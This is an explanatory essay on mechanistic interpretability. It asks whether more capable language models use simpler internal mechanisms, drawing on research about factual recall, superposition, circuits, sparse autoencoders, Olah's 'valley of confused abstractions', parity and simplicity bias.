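# Do stronger language models have simpler internal mechanisms?

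## What would it mean for a stronger model to be simpler inside?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A training procedure sets its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, by correcting its predictions on large amounts of writing. Developers design this procedure, but nobody designs the internal steps by which the trained model turns an input into an output. Researchers call those steps the model's mechanism, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

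The mechanisms researchers have recovered so far tend to look messy. A model may use dozens of parts to answer an easy question correctly, and several of those parts also do unrelated work. Some interpretability researchers suspect that this is partly because the models are weak, and a model that has not learned the right concept relies on many partial cues instead. If so, the mechanisms should become cleaner as models improve, at least for a while. The rising stretch of a curve that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah once drew depicts this trend. It is just as natural to guess the opposite, because a stronger model can do more and presumably needs more machinery to do it. People disagree partly because "simpler" can mean at least three different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what is inside a model.

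### How a transformer finds "Paris"

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model whose internals researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

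Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every token. If $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $a$ the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then the vector that leaves is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a + m.$$

The old vector stays in the sum. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream, and whatever a layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

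Only attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head at the final token, "is", gives a weight to every token up to that point, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Separate sets of matrices determine where the head takes information from and what it takes. The MLP works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest probability.

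The prompt does not contain "Paris", so the model has to add it to the stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this kind of recall in GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They found three steps. MLPs in the early layers add many associated attributes to the stream at the subject, "France". Information about the relation, "capital of", moves to the final token. Attention heads in the upper layers then move the matching attribute from the subject to the final token. They found this extraction by attention heads in about 70 per cent of the predictions.

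Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, describe a different last step. They applied the model's final conversion at every layer to see which word the stream stood for there. In one example from GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the final token stood for "Poland" after layer 18, and the MLP in layer 19 added a vector that turned it into "Warsaw". The same vector also worked for other countries. When they inserted it into a run on nonsense text in which the stream stood for a country, the right capital rose on average from roughly tenth place to third, and came first 21.3 per cent of the time. So a model can have more than one way to get from a country to its capital, and a description of the mechanism has to cover every route that contributes.

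### Features and superposition

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while it runs, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed after training. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that stands for one property of the input. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares features to sliders that attention heads and MLPs set as a token moves through the layers. At "France" there might be one slider for "is a country" and another for "in Europe". In the simplest case, Beckmann notes, a single weight can store a fact by connecting two features, so that a high setting of one slider pushes up another.

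Some neurons respond to one coherent concept, and researchers call these monosemantic. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the effect in miniature. Their network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the list:

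$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and only two dimensions, the five directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. When the features are often active together, the network represents only the two most important. When each feature is rarely active, it stores extra ones at overlapping angles. An active feature then also appears as a faint activation of its neighbours, which is called interference. The offset and the ReLU filter out some of it. The remaining interference reduces accuracy, but if two features almost never occur together, the loss is small and the benefit of storing more features outweighs it.

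This makes the model harder to interpret. The neuron that is active on "France" may also be active on a kind of cheese and a programming keyword, so its activity alone does not show which of them the model is processing.

### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on one task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a graph of nodes and weighted connections, and a circuit as the part of that graph responsible for one behaviour. The nodes may be features or coarser components such as whole attention heads.

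Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model. In ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and see how the behaviour changes. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by as much as 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, but at earlier layers. This showed that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

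Activation patching, a more delicate method, replaces a vector inside the model with one saved from another run. For example, we can run the model on "The capital of France is", save the vector at "France" in some middle layer, and paste it over the vector at "Poland" when the model runs on "The capital of Poland is". If the answer changes from "Warsaw" to "Paris", the pasted vector carried the information that decides the answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, did this with years instead of countries, on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Pasting in the vector from another year raised the score of the right answer for that year, lowered the score of the original answer, and left the answers for other years almost unchanged. They also found a parallel route, through which the final token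 takes the year directly from the prompt. For most queries, the model used both routes, and their contributions added together.

Researchers can also add a vector to a model's activations. In an example from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-J normally continues a sentence about a visit to Italy with "Florence", but continues it with "Rome" when a "country-capital" vector is added.

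A circuit is only worth the name if it does the job by itself, and faithfulness is the measure of that. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, computes it as

$$F = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here $Y$ measures the behaviour, for example as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Warsaw". Suppose $Y$ is 6 on the France prompt and −4 on the Poland prompt. We then keep the circuit's connections at their France values and set everything else to its Poland values. If $Y$ is now 5, faithfulness is (5 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 90 per cent. A circuit that must reach 85 per cent faithfulness can be much smaller than one that must reach 95, so a circuit's size means little without the threshold.

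### Splitting activations into features

Circuits made of whole heads and neurons still have the problem of polysemantic parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads are often polysemantic too, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Much recent work therefore begins by looking for better units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on a large model's activations. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Elimadi's autoencoders have 12,288 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, with 32 active per token on average. Researchers hope that the active directions are the model's own features, separated from superposition.

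A sparse autoencoder describes a single point in the computation, while a transcoder imitates a step by using a large set of sparsely active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature drives the next. Some of these features are easy to recognise. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares a model before and after an edit that makes it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. One of the features that drop out after the edit is most active on a phrase about the Louvre Museum in Paris.

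Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used transcoders on a prompt similar to the France one. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones instead, the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside these two steps.

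These tools give an approximate picture. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model led to the same next token as the original model on half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A more basic objection is that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the network it imitates, which makes it hard to trace its features back to the parameters that perform the computation. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits up the parameters themselves, so far only in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

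### Three meanings of "simpler"

A weak model and a strong model can both complete "The capital of France is" correctly, even if the strong one has learned a thousand times more facts.

Per-task complexity is how much it takes to describe the mechanism a model uses for one fixed task. Elimadi measures it by the smallest faithful circuit, and stresses that two models with the same behaviour need not have equally complex mechanisms. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a weak model might reach "Paris" by adding up many hints, such as "capital" favouring large cities, "France" favouring French names, and "Paris" being a common word. A strong model might go directly from a France feature to its capital, which would make it simpler on this measure.

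Total complexity is how much it takes to describe everything a model has learned. A stronger model can be more complex in total even if each of its mechanisms is simpler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model stores a thousand facts and uses 40 parts to recall each, while a strong model stores a million and uses 10 parts for each. If no two facts shared a part, the weak model would need 40,000 parts and the strong one 10 million. The strong model would use a quarter as many parts per fact but 250 times as many overall.

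Real models do share parts, such as the vector that turns countries into capitals, and sharing slows the growth but cannot eliminate it. A model can store the step from country to capital once, but "Paris" can't be derived from the name "France", so the model must store that pair separately, as it must every other arbitrary fact.

Interpretability tools show the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to find components that add up to the entire model, with as few as possible mattering on any given input.

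Legibility is how easily a person can understand a mechanism, whatever its size. A printed list of all the world's capitals is long but legible. Sharkey and colleagues cite a network that was small but hard to understand, a transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding and carrying as people would, it used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Similarly, the strong model could get from "France" to "Paris" in very few steps and still use a feature that people have no word for, while each of the weak model's many hints might be obvious.

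In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) formalize this separation by splitting the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the model's components and their wiring, and depends only on the model. The second relates those components to human concepts, and depends on who is interpreting them. Shortening the first part can lengthen the second. The researchers expect both to shrink together in most cases, because the regularities that help a model solve a task are often ones people use too, but they call this a conjecture and none of their proofs rely on it.

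So a stronger model can use a simpler mechanism to produce the answer "Paris" without being simpler as a whole, and it can remain unclear whether a person could understand that mechanism.

### Scale and capability

"Stronger" can refer to a model's scale or its capability. Scale here means the number of parameters, with the amount of training data stated separately. Capability means how well the model performs, either on a named task or by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text. Larger models are usually more capable, because developers tend to give them more data and computing power. But in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's Gopher, with 280 billion, after training on more than four times as much text.

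Models of the same size can also differ in strength. Niwa and colleagues tested several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about facts that change over time, and kept the four that scored best. A study can also rank models by performance alone. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) does this for 48 models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of what a model can do.

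The suspicion that a model's mechanisms are messy because the model is weak is about capability, but size also changes a model's internals. A larger model has more layers and heads over which a mechanism could spread, and more neurons, so there is less need for features to share them. If a larger model has a smaller circuit for capitals, that could be because it is better at the task or because it has more room for its features.

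### The hypothesis in testable form

To test the idea, researchers have to fix a task, such as naming the capitals of a given list of countries, and a level of faithfulness. They also have to exclude models that cannot do the task, since those models have no circuit for it to measure. The remaining models may score nearly the same on the task, so researchers have to rank them by another measure of capability, such as loss or a broad index.

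Some complexity will remain however good the model gets, because the list of capitals itself takes up space. The hypothesis is that, for a fixed task, the complexity above this minimum falls as capability rises, because the weaker model needed extra parts to make up for something it had not learned or had no room to represent.

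## Why might a weak model be more complicated inside than a strong one?

The idea goes back to a graph that Chris Olah drew for a talk around 2017, when he was studying image-recognition networks. It reached a wider audience when the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post about Olah's thinking on how to make artificial general intelligence safe. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views.

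The horizontal axis of the graph is the strength of a model, and the vertical axis is how easy the model is to interpret. The curve starts high, with very simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input matters. For somewhat stronger models, the curve drops into what people now call the valley of confused abstractions. Olah's explanation, as Hubinger reports it, is that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and instead use "confused concepts that don't quite track the real thing". Stronger models have enough capacity, so their concepts become crisp and the curve climbs until performance is roughly human. Beyond that point, Olah expected the curve to fall again, because the concepts would still be crisp but people would no longer share them. Hubinger suspected that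 this last drop occurs because a person is interpreting the model without help, and that with help from AI systems the curve might level off or even keep rising.

The graph plots legibility, and the claim about complexity comes from Olah's explanation of the valley. Models in the valley are both complex and hard to read, because many confused concepts take a long description and are difficult to understand. Past the peak, stronger models could keep getting simpler even after they stop getting easier for people to read.

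### Olah's six explanations

Olah has since asked people not to take the graph too seriously, in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a post about whether the curve applies to language models. Even in 2017, he wrote, it was "a vague intuition". But he did think that some models become harder to understand and then easier. His first examples were networks that recognize handwritten digits, where one with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, are perhaps slightly easier, and the stronger image models AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier still.

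He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic. A more systematic study of nine vision models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), found no effect of scale on interpretability.

Olah then listed six possible causes of the pattern, if it is real. His original idea, modelling limits, was that a weak model cannot represent the right abstraction and instead combines poor heuristics, which are far more complicated.

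The cause could also be overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common. Features that pick out individual examples may be harder to interpret. The stronger image models were trained on a harder dataset, ImageNet, and perhaps overfitted less as a result. If so, the difference came from the data rather than the models' strength.

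A third possible explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons. Features may have to share less in a model with more neurons, so its neurons would look cleaner even if the features themselves were no better.

Olah also suggested that overfitting and superposition could reinforce each other. Features that share neurons interfere only when they are active together. Two unrelated features that are each active on one input in ten coincide on one input in a hundred. If each is active on only one input in a million, as a feature for a memorised example might be, they coincide on one in a trillion, so sharing neurons causes almost no interference. An overfitted network might therefore be hard to read because it has packed so many rare features into the same neurons, even if each feature would make sense separately.

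His fifth explanation covers other interactions of this kind. For example, a weak model's odd heuristics might themselves be rare enough to pack into superposition. His last explanation is that the pattern is specific to vision models, or just to the ones he studied.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is overfitting, more training data should make a model's mechanisms simpler even if its size stays the same. If the cause is superposition alone, the weak model's mechanism may be no more complex than the strong one's, and a tool that separated the features properly would remove the apparent difference. The weak model should still need more steps or more features for the same task after that separation only if modelling limits are part of the cause. The fifth explanation is hard to test because the limit would cause the superposition, but only the superposition would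 be visible.

Olah suspected a mix of several causes, but for language models he thought superposition was "really the driving force", since their features seem to be active much more rarely than those of vision models. Elsewhere, he describes an experience from the early days of Anthropic that also suggests this. He studied how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions, and soon found partial explanations. When he went back to ordinary text, the components he thought he understood were doing other things, often most of the time. He strongly suspected that the arithmetic had a neat explanation, but that nobody could find it without first dealing with superposition.

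That is a problem for the hypothesis as well as for the researcher. If superposition explains most of the mess in language models, a stronger model might look tidier or messier for reasons unrelated to whether it has learned better concepts.

### The argument from modelling limits

Olah's original idea is the one that would make strong models simpler in their mechanisms. Neither he nor Hubinger sets it out in steps, but it seems to need five premises:

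1. The right concept for a task has a short description.
2. A limited model cannot express that concept.
3. The limited model approximates it with many partial cues.
4. The cues take more describing than the concept would.
5. With more capacity, training finds the concept and the model stops relying on the cues.

Parity is a clear example from logic of a limit forcing complexity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, 512 have parity 1.

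Suppose we may only use a two-level formula, an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of conditions such as "bit 1 is on" and "bit 2 is off". Every term has to specify all 10 bits. If a term left out bit 7, flipping that bit would leave the term true but change the parity, so the formula would be wrong on one of the two strings. Each term therefore matches exactly one string, and the formula needs a separate term for each of the $2^{9} = 512$ odd strings.

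Now suppose we may chain operations together. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. We can feed it the first two bits, feed the result and the third bit into another XOR gate, and so on:

$$\text{parity} = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_{10}.$$

The chain needs 9 gates for 10 bits. For $n$ bits, it needs $n-1$ gates, while the two-level formula needs $2^{n-1}$ terms. At 20 bits, that is 19 gates compared with 524,288 terms.

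The chain stays short even if we don't allow XOR, the parity of two bits, as a basic gate. We can build each XOR from three AND and OR gates, as (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), so 27 of these gates are enough for the chain. Most of the saving comes from the first extra level. If we split the 10 bits into four blocks of two or three, a three-level formula needs only 33 gates, compared with 513 for the two-level one (512 ANDs and the final OR). All these formulas compute the same function, which needs a long description only when the formula has to be shallow.

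Transformers have limits of this kind too. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs. These models work largely through rules called skip-trigrams, such as raising the probability of "mind" when "keep" came earlier and the current word is "in". In such a model, what a head adds to the output depends on the earlier word it attends to, not on the current one. A head that uses "keep" to promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Olah, a coauthor, says these extra rules appear to be bugs, though other heads or the model's statistics on which words follow each other may compensate for them.

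The limited model can make the mistake and stay simple. The argument holds only if the model uses other parts to correct the mistake, because it then needs more machinery than a model that could take both words into account at once.

### Where the argument can fail

The first premise is most likely to hold for tasks that follow a rule, like parity. It fails for arbitrary facts, such as the list of capitals, which no concept can compress. Much of what a language model learns is somewhere in between. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* gives the hypothetical example of GPT-2 being too small to grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, while a larger model does. Suppose a model knows 20 facts about cheese in each of 10 languages. If it stores them separately for each language, it needs 200 associations. If it has one cheese feature, it needs 10 links from words to the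 feature and 20 from the feature to facts, or 30 in total. The facts are still arbitrary, but the model learns each one once instead of ten times.

Even where a short description exists, researchers may not be able to find it. Daniel Filan made this point in a later review under Hubinger's post. He wrote that people have concepts that other people can easily understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring and chemistry. He also found the evidence from image models weak, because it showed human-looking concepts but not how the network built them.

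The second premise depends heavily on what the model's parts can do. Parity of 10 bits needs 512 terms in a two-level formula, but a neural network with one hidden layer can compute it with 10 neurons. Neuron $k$ switches on when at least $k$ of the bits are on, and the network adds the outputs of the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If seven bits are on, neurons 1 to 7 are active and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight are on, it is 0. The network is as shallow as the formula but about fifty times smaller, because each neuron can test how many bits are on. A small model may therefore be able to express a concept that looks hard in another notation.

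A small model can probably express nearly any single concept if it uses enough of its capacity, but it can't express all of them. Olah describes something like this for attention heads, though he draws on intuitions from toy models. He expects a sufficiently important attention pattern to get a clean representation if the model has enough capacity. Below that is a borderline range where the important patterns mostly get a head each, and this gradually degrades until the heads are so polysemantic that nobody can understand them. If he is right, a weak model could handle common tasks cleanly and rare ones messily. Researchers comparing a weak and a strong model would then learn more by testing a rarer fact, such as the capital of Kyrgyzstan, than the capital of France. They might find no difference on France because it is important enough for both models to have learned it well.

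Partial cues, the third premise, are useful only if they carry information about the answer. In parity they don't, because if the bits are random, any nine of them give no information about the parity of all ten. A formula that keeps only 100 of the 512 terms is right on the 512 even strings and on 100 of the odd ones, or about 60 per cent of all strings, which is barely better than guessing. Partial cues are much more informative in language. The word "France" alone makes "Paris" a good guess, and "capital" makes it a better one. So the argument is more plausible for language than for parity, even though parity illustrates a limit more clearly.

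But a weak model may use only one good cue. A model that answers "Paris" whenever "France" appears has a very simple mechanism and is often right. That undermines the fourth premise for the weakest models, because one or two crude cues take less capacity than the concept. Complexity would rise as a model gained capacity for more cues, and fall only once the concept had replaced them. This would also explain why Olah's curve starts high, since the simplest models have too little capacity to be confusing.

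The fifth premise seems the shakiest. A larger model can express the concept, but it also has room for more cues, and training does not necessarily produce the simpler solution. Long parities are a standard example of functions that have short descriptions but are hard for networks to learn from examples, because getting part of one right barely improves the network's predictions. The argument from limits does not settle whether training tends towards short solutions, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias.

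A model can also keep its cues after it learns the concept, because training puts little pressure on it to remove a cue that does no harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, kept its shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. A model with both the right concept and the heuristic takes longer to describe than a model with only one of them.

### A small network has little room for complexity

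One objection is that a small network has too few parameters to be very complicated. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, which fill about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. Listing the parameters and the layout describes the model completely, so no description needs to be much longer than that. The same list for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would fill 350 gigabytes, though a strong model might not use all of that capacity.

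This is right about total complexity, and Olah never claimed otherwise. Hubinger reports that Olah expected the readable code recovered from a network to be gigantic, perhaps on the scale of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The claim that still holds is about complexity per unit of competence, meaning how much machinery a model uses for each thing it gets right.

Parity illustrates the distinction. A formula limited to 100 terms is much less complex than the full list of 512, but it is wrong more often. Compared with always answering "even", it gains 100 right answers, or one per term. The XOR chain is smaller than the 100-term formula, with only 9 gates, yet it gains 512 right answers, or about 57 per gate.

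Such ratios can mislead in real models, because a model that does more tasks also spreads its shared machinery over more of them. Both GPT-2 and GPT-3 have to turn tokens into vectors and keep track of word order, and this machinery would look smaller per task in GPT-3 even if every mechanism were as messy as before. Per-task complexity, which looks only at the mechanism for one task, avoids this problem. The ceiling on parameters doesn't affect it either, because that mechanism is a tiny part of even a small model, so GPT-2 Small has plenty of room for a needlessly complicated way of naming capitals.

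### Researchers disagree about language models

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a prevailing expectation that larger models are harder to interpret, but reports the opposite for models that the company trained specifically to be interpretable. People who study ordinary language models disagree about the question, mostly based on experience and hunches.

Neel Nanda, who worked with Olah on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, doubts that the valley exists in language. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes him in an exchange pointing out that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". He said that tiny image models had turned out to be really hard to interpret, while tiny transformers were fairly easy.

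The author answered that this still fits the graph. One-layer transformers could be on the high part of the curve at the left, with GPT-2 near the bottom of the valley and the larger models of the time not yet out of it. That is possible, but it removes most of the graph's content, because the axis for strength has no units and one can place any model wherever the curve happens to match. Larger models can be placed in the valley if they are harder to read, or on the way out of it if they are easier. The author also noted that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, so it is unclear where the human-level peak should be. Language models pass people at different tasks at different times, so a usable version of the curve would probably have to cover only one task.

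The smallest transformers are easy to interpret because, with one layer of attention and no MLPs, most of what the model does is in its table of skip-trigrams, which a patient person can read. The entries do interact, and Olah compares them to proteins that compete to bind to the same target, because when two skip-trigrams apply at once, the one that attracts more attention can block the other. The table is legible, but it is long and full of rules that a better model would not need. So Nanda's observation is stronger evidence against a valley in legibility than against the idea that weak models use more machinery for each thing they get right.

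Commenters under the valley post suggested other ways to reconcile the two views. One guessed that text suits clean, logical algorithms because it arrives in discrete units, while an image model has to use many of its parameters just to turn pixels into something meaningful. The same commenter had found a tiny modular-addition model very clean, but Sharkey and colleagues use that task as their example of a small network that was hard to understand. How clean such a model looks depends a lot on whether one already knows about the Fourier transform. Another commenter proposed changing the vertical axis to the total amount of capability that people can understand. We may understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little, so a large model could score higher on that axis even if we didn't understand most of it.

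Nanda took a similar position two years later, in the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*, a progress report on a programme of alignment research. A commenter had passed on "word on the street" among interpretability researchers that more techniques work, and give more signal, on bigger and smarter language models, presumably because those models have more structured representations. Nanda replied that this was not at all obvious to him, and that he would "weakly bet" that larger models are harder to interpret, even setting aside that they have more capabilities to study. So he wasn't only saying that larger models are more complex in total. Someone else asked for an example of a technique that works better on larger models.

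Both could be right about what they had seen. Another participant compared models to cliffs, suggesting that climbing tools might work better on big cliffs but small cliffs would still be easier to climb because their routes are shorter and less technical. Similarly, a method for finding features might produce cleaner features in a large model, but explaining the whole model would still take far longer. Informal reports like these are at best indirect evidence about mechanisms. A technique can fail on a small model because the model's mechanisms are messy, or because the model never learned the behaviour the researcher was looking for.

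Another commenter in the thread thought interpretability works best on models of middling capability, but stressed that this was a personal view. On this view, models below about the level of GPT-2 are too primitive to think like humans, so researchers' intuitions about them fail. Far above that level, experiments become slow and expensive, and sparse autoencoders have to grow with the model. This is nearly Olah's curve without its first peak, and it conflicts with Nanda's experience that the tiniest transformers are easy to interpret.

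The same commenter gave a more fundamental reason why the strongest models might cause trouble: the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If we allow two directions to be within about 12 degrees of a right angle, then by a standard argument $N$ dimensions have room for at least $e^{0.01N}$ of them. That is about 2,000 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and more than $10^{53}$ for GPT-3, which has 12,288. No model will learn that many features, so a wide model has little need to save space. It could use the extra room to keep its existing features further apart, which would reduce interference, or to store vastly more features, many of them finer or more complex than any in the small model.

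Which of these happens presumably depends on how much there is left to learn. One participant suspected that a larger model of the same capability would have less superposition and so be easier to interpret, and a reply suggested trying the ideas on absurdly oversized image models. Someone also asked Nanda whether he expected Claude 3 Opus to be harder to interpret than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is useful because Sonnet was newer and did better on most tests, but people generally assume it is smaller (Anthropic has not published the size of either). Sonnet should have the simpler mechanisms on tasks it has learned better if modelling limits make models messy, but Opus should have them if the main cause is lack of room.

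## Does a larger network learn a simpler or a more complex program?

The argument from modelling limits doesn't settle whether training favours short solutions once a model is large enough to contain them. Some theories imply that larger networks learn simpler solutions, and others that they keep adding mechanisms. Researchers have also tried to measure the complexity of whole models, which tests the theories more directly.

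### How extra parameters can favour simple solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that deep networks tend towards simple fits to their data, and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". A linear model shows one way that adding parameters can make a solution simpler.

Suppose the model has to output 1 for a single training example, which has one feature with the value 0.5. Only a weight of 2 fits. If we add a second feature, also with the value 0.5, any two weights that sum to 2 will fit, and the training procedure decides between them. Gradient descent from zero, the standard way to train such a model, arrives at the weights with the smallest sum of squares:

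$$\min \sum_i w_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i = y.$$

The solution here is two weights of 1, whose squares sum to 2, compared with 4 for the single weight. With $k$ such features, each weight is $2/k$ and the sum is $4/k$. More features cannot raise this minimum, because the extra weights could be zero. Smaller weights also make the output less sensitive to changes in the input, so the larger model has learned a smoother function.

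But with 100 features, the model uses all 100, each with a weight of 0.02. Although the function is smoother, its mechanism has 100 parts instead of one. So a bias towards simple functions is not necessarily the bias towards simple mechanisms that the hypothesis about stronger language models requires.

Double descent is the classic illustration of simplicity bias. As a network grows while its dataset stays the same, its error on new examples first falls, then rises around the size at which it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Very few solutions fit the training data around the peak, and they tend to be erratic, but many fit once the network is larger. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the effect to inductive biases, the tendencies that favour some of these solutions over others.

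*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the curve in an image network and in a linear model. In both, the second fall in error closely follows a fall in effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in one direction of parameter space, and $\alpha$ sets how much curvature a direction needs in order to count. With $\alpha = 1$, three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01, or 1.5 effective parameters. A larger network can therefore have fewer effective parameters than a smaller one that fits the same data. The number of effective parameters is a measure of the network's total complexity.

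Double descent shows that increasing a network's size can make it simpler when the data stay the same, but it is weak evidence about what happens when both grow. Developers tend to train larger language models on more data, so the larger model has more to fit. A language model whose size and training data are balanced to make the best use of computing power gets about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and its loss on that text stays far above zero.

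### Do capable models converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues use simplicity bias to help argue that the representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, even if one model processes images and the other text. They also give two other reasons. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A model that only has to recognise "Paris" as a capital can represent it in many ways, but one that must also predict its river, language and museums has fewer options. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation and to find it. Simplicity bias then rules out many of the needlessly complicated representations that a large model could also express.

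To test for convergence, researchers can give two models matching inputs, such as images and their captions, and check whether both treat the same items as similar. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, is the average overlap between the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A and the $k$ closest in model B:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With 1,024 items and $k = 10$, two unrelated models would score about 1 per cent by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

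Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate scores of how similar two models' representations are. The chance level of one such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), grows with the width of the representations relative to the number of items. Depth can also inflate scores because researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that images no longer matched their captions, recomputed the score many times, and found the threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or zero if the original score $s$ is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

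Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

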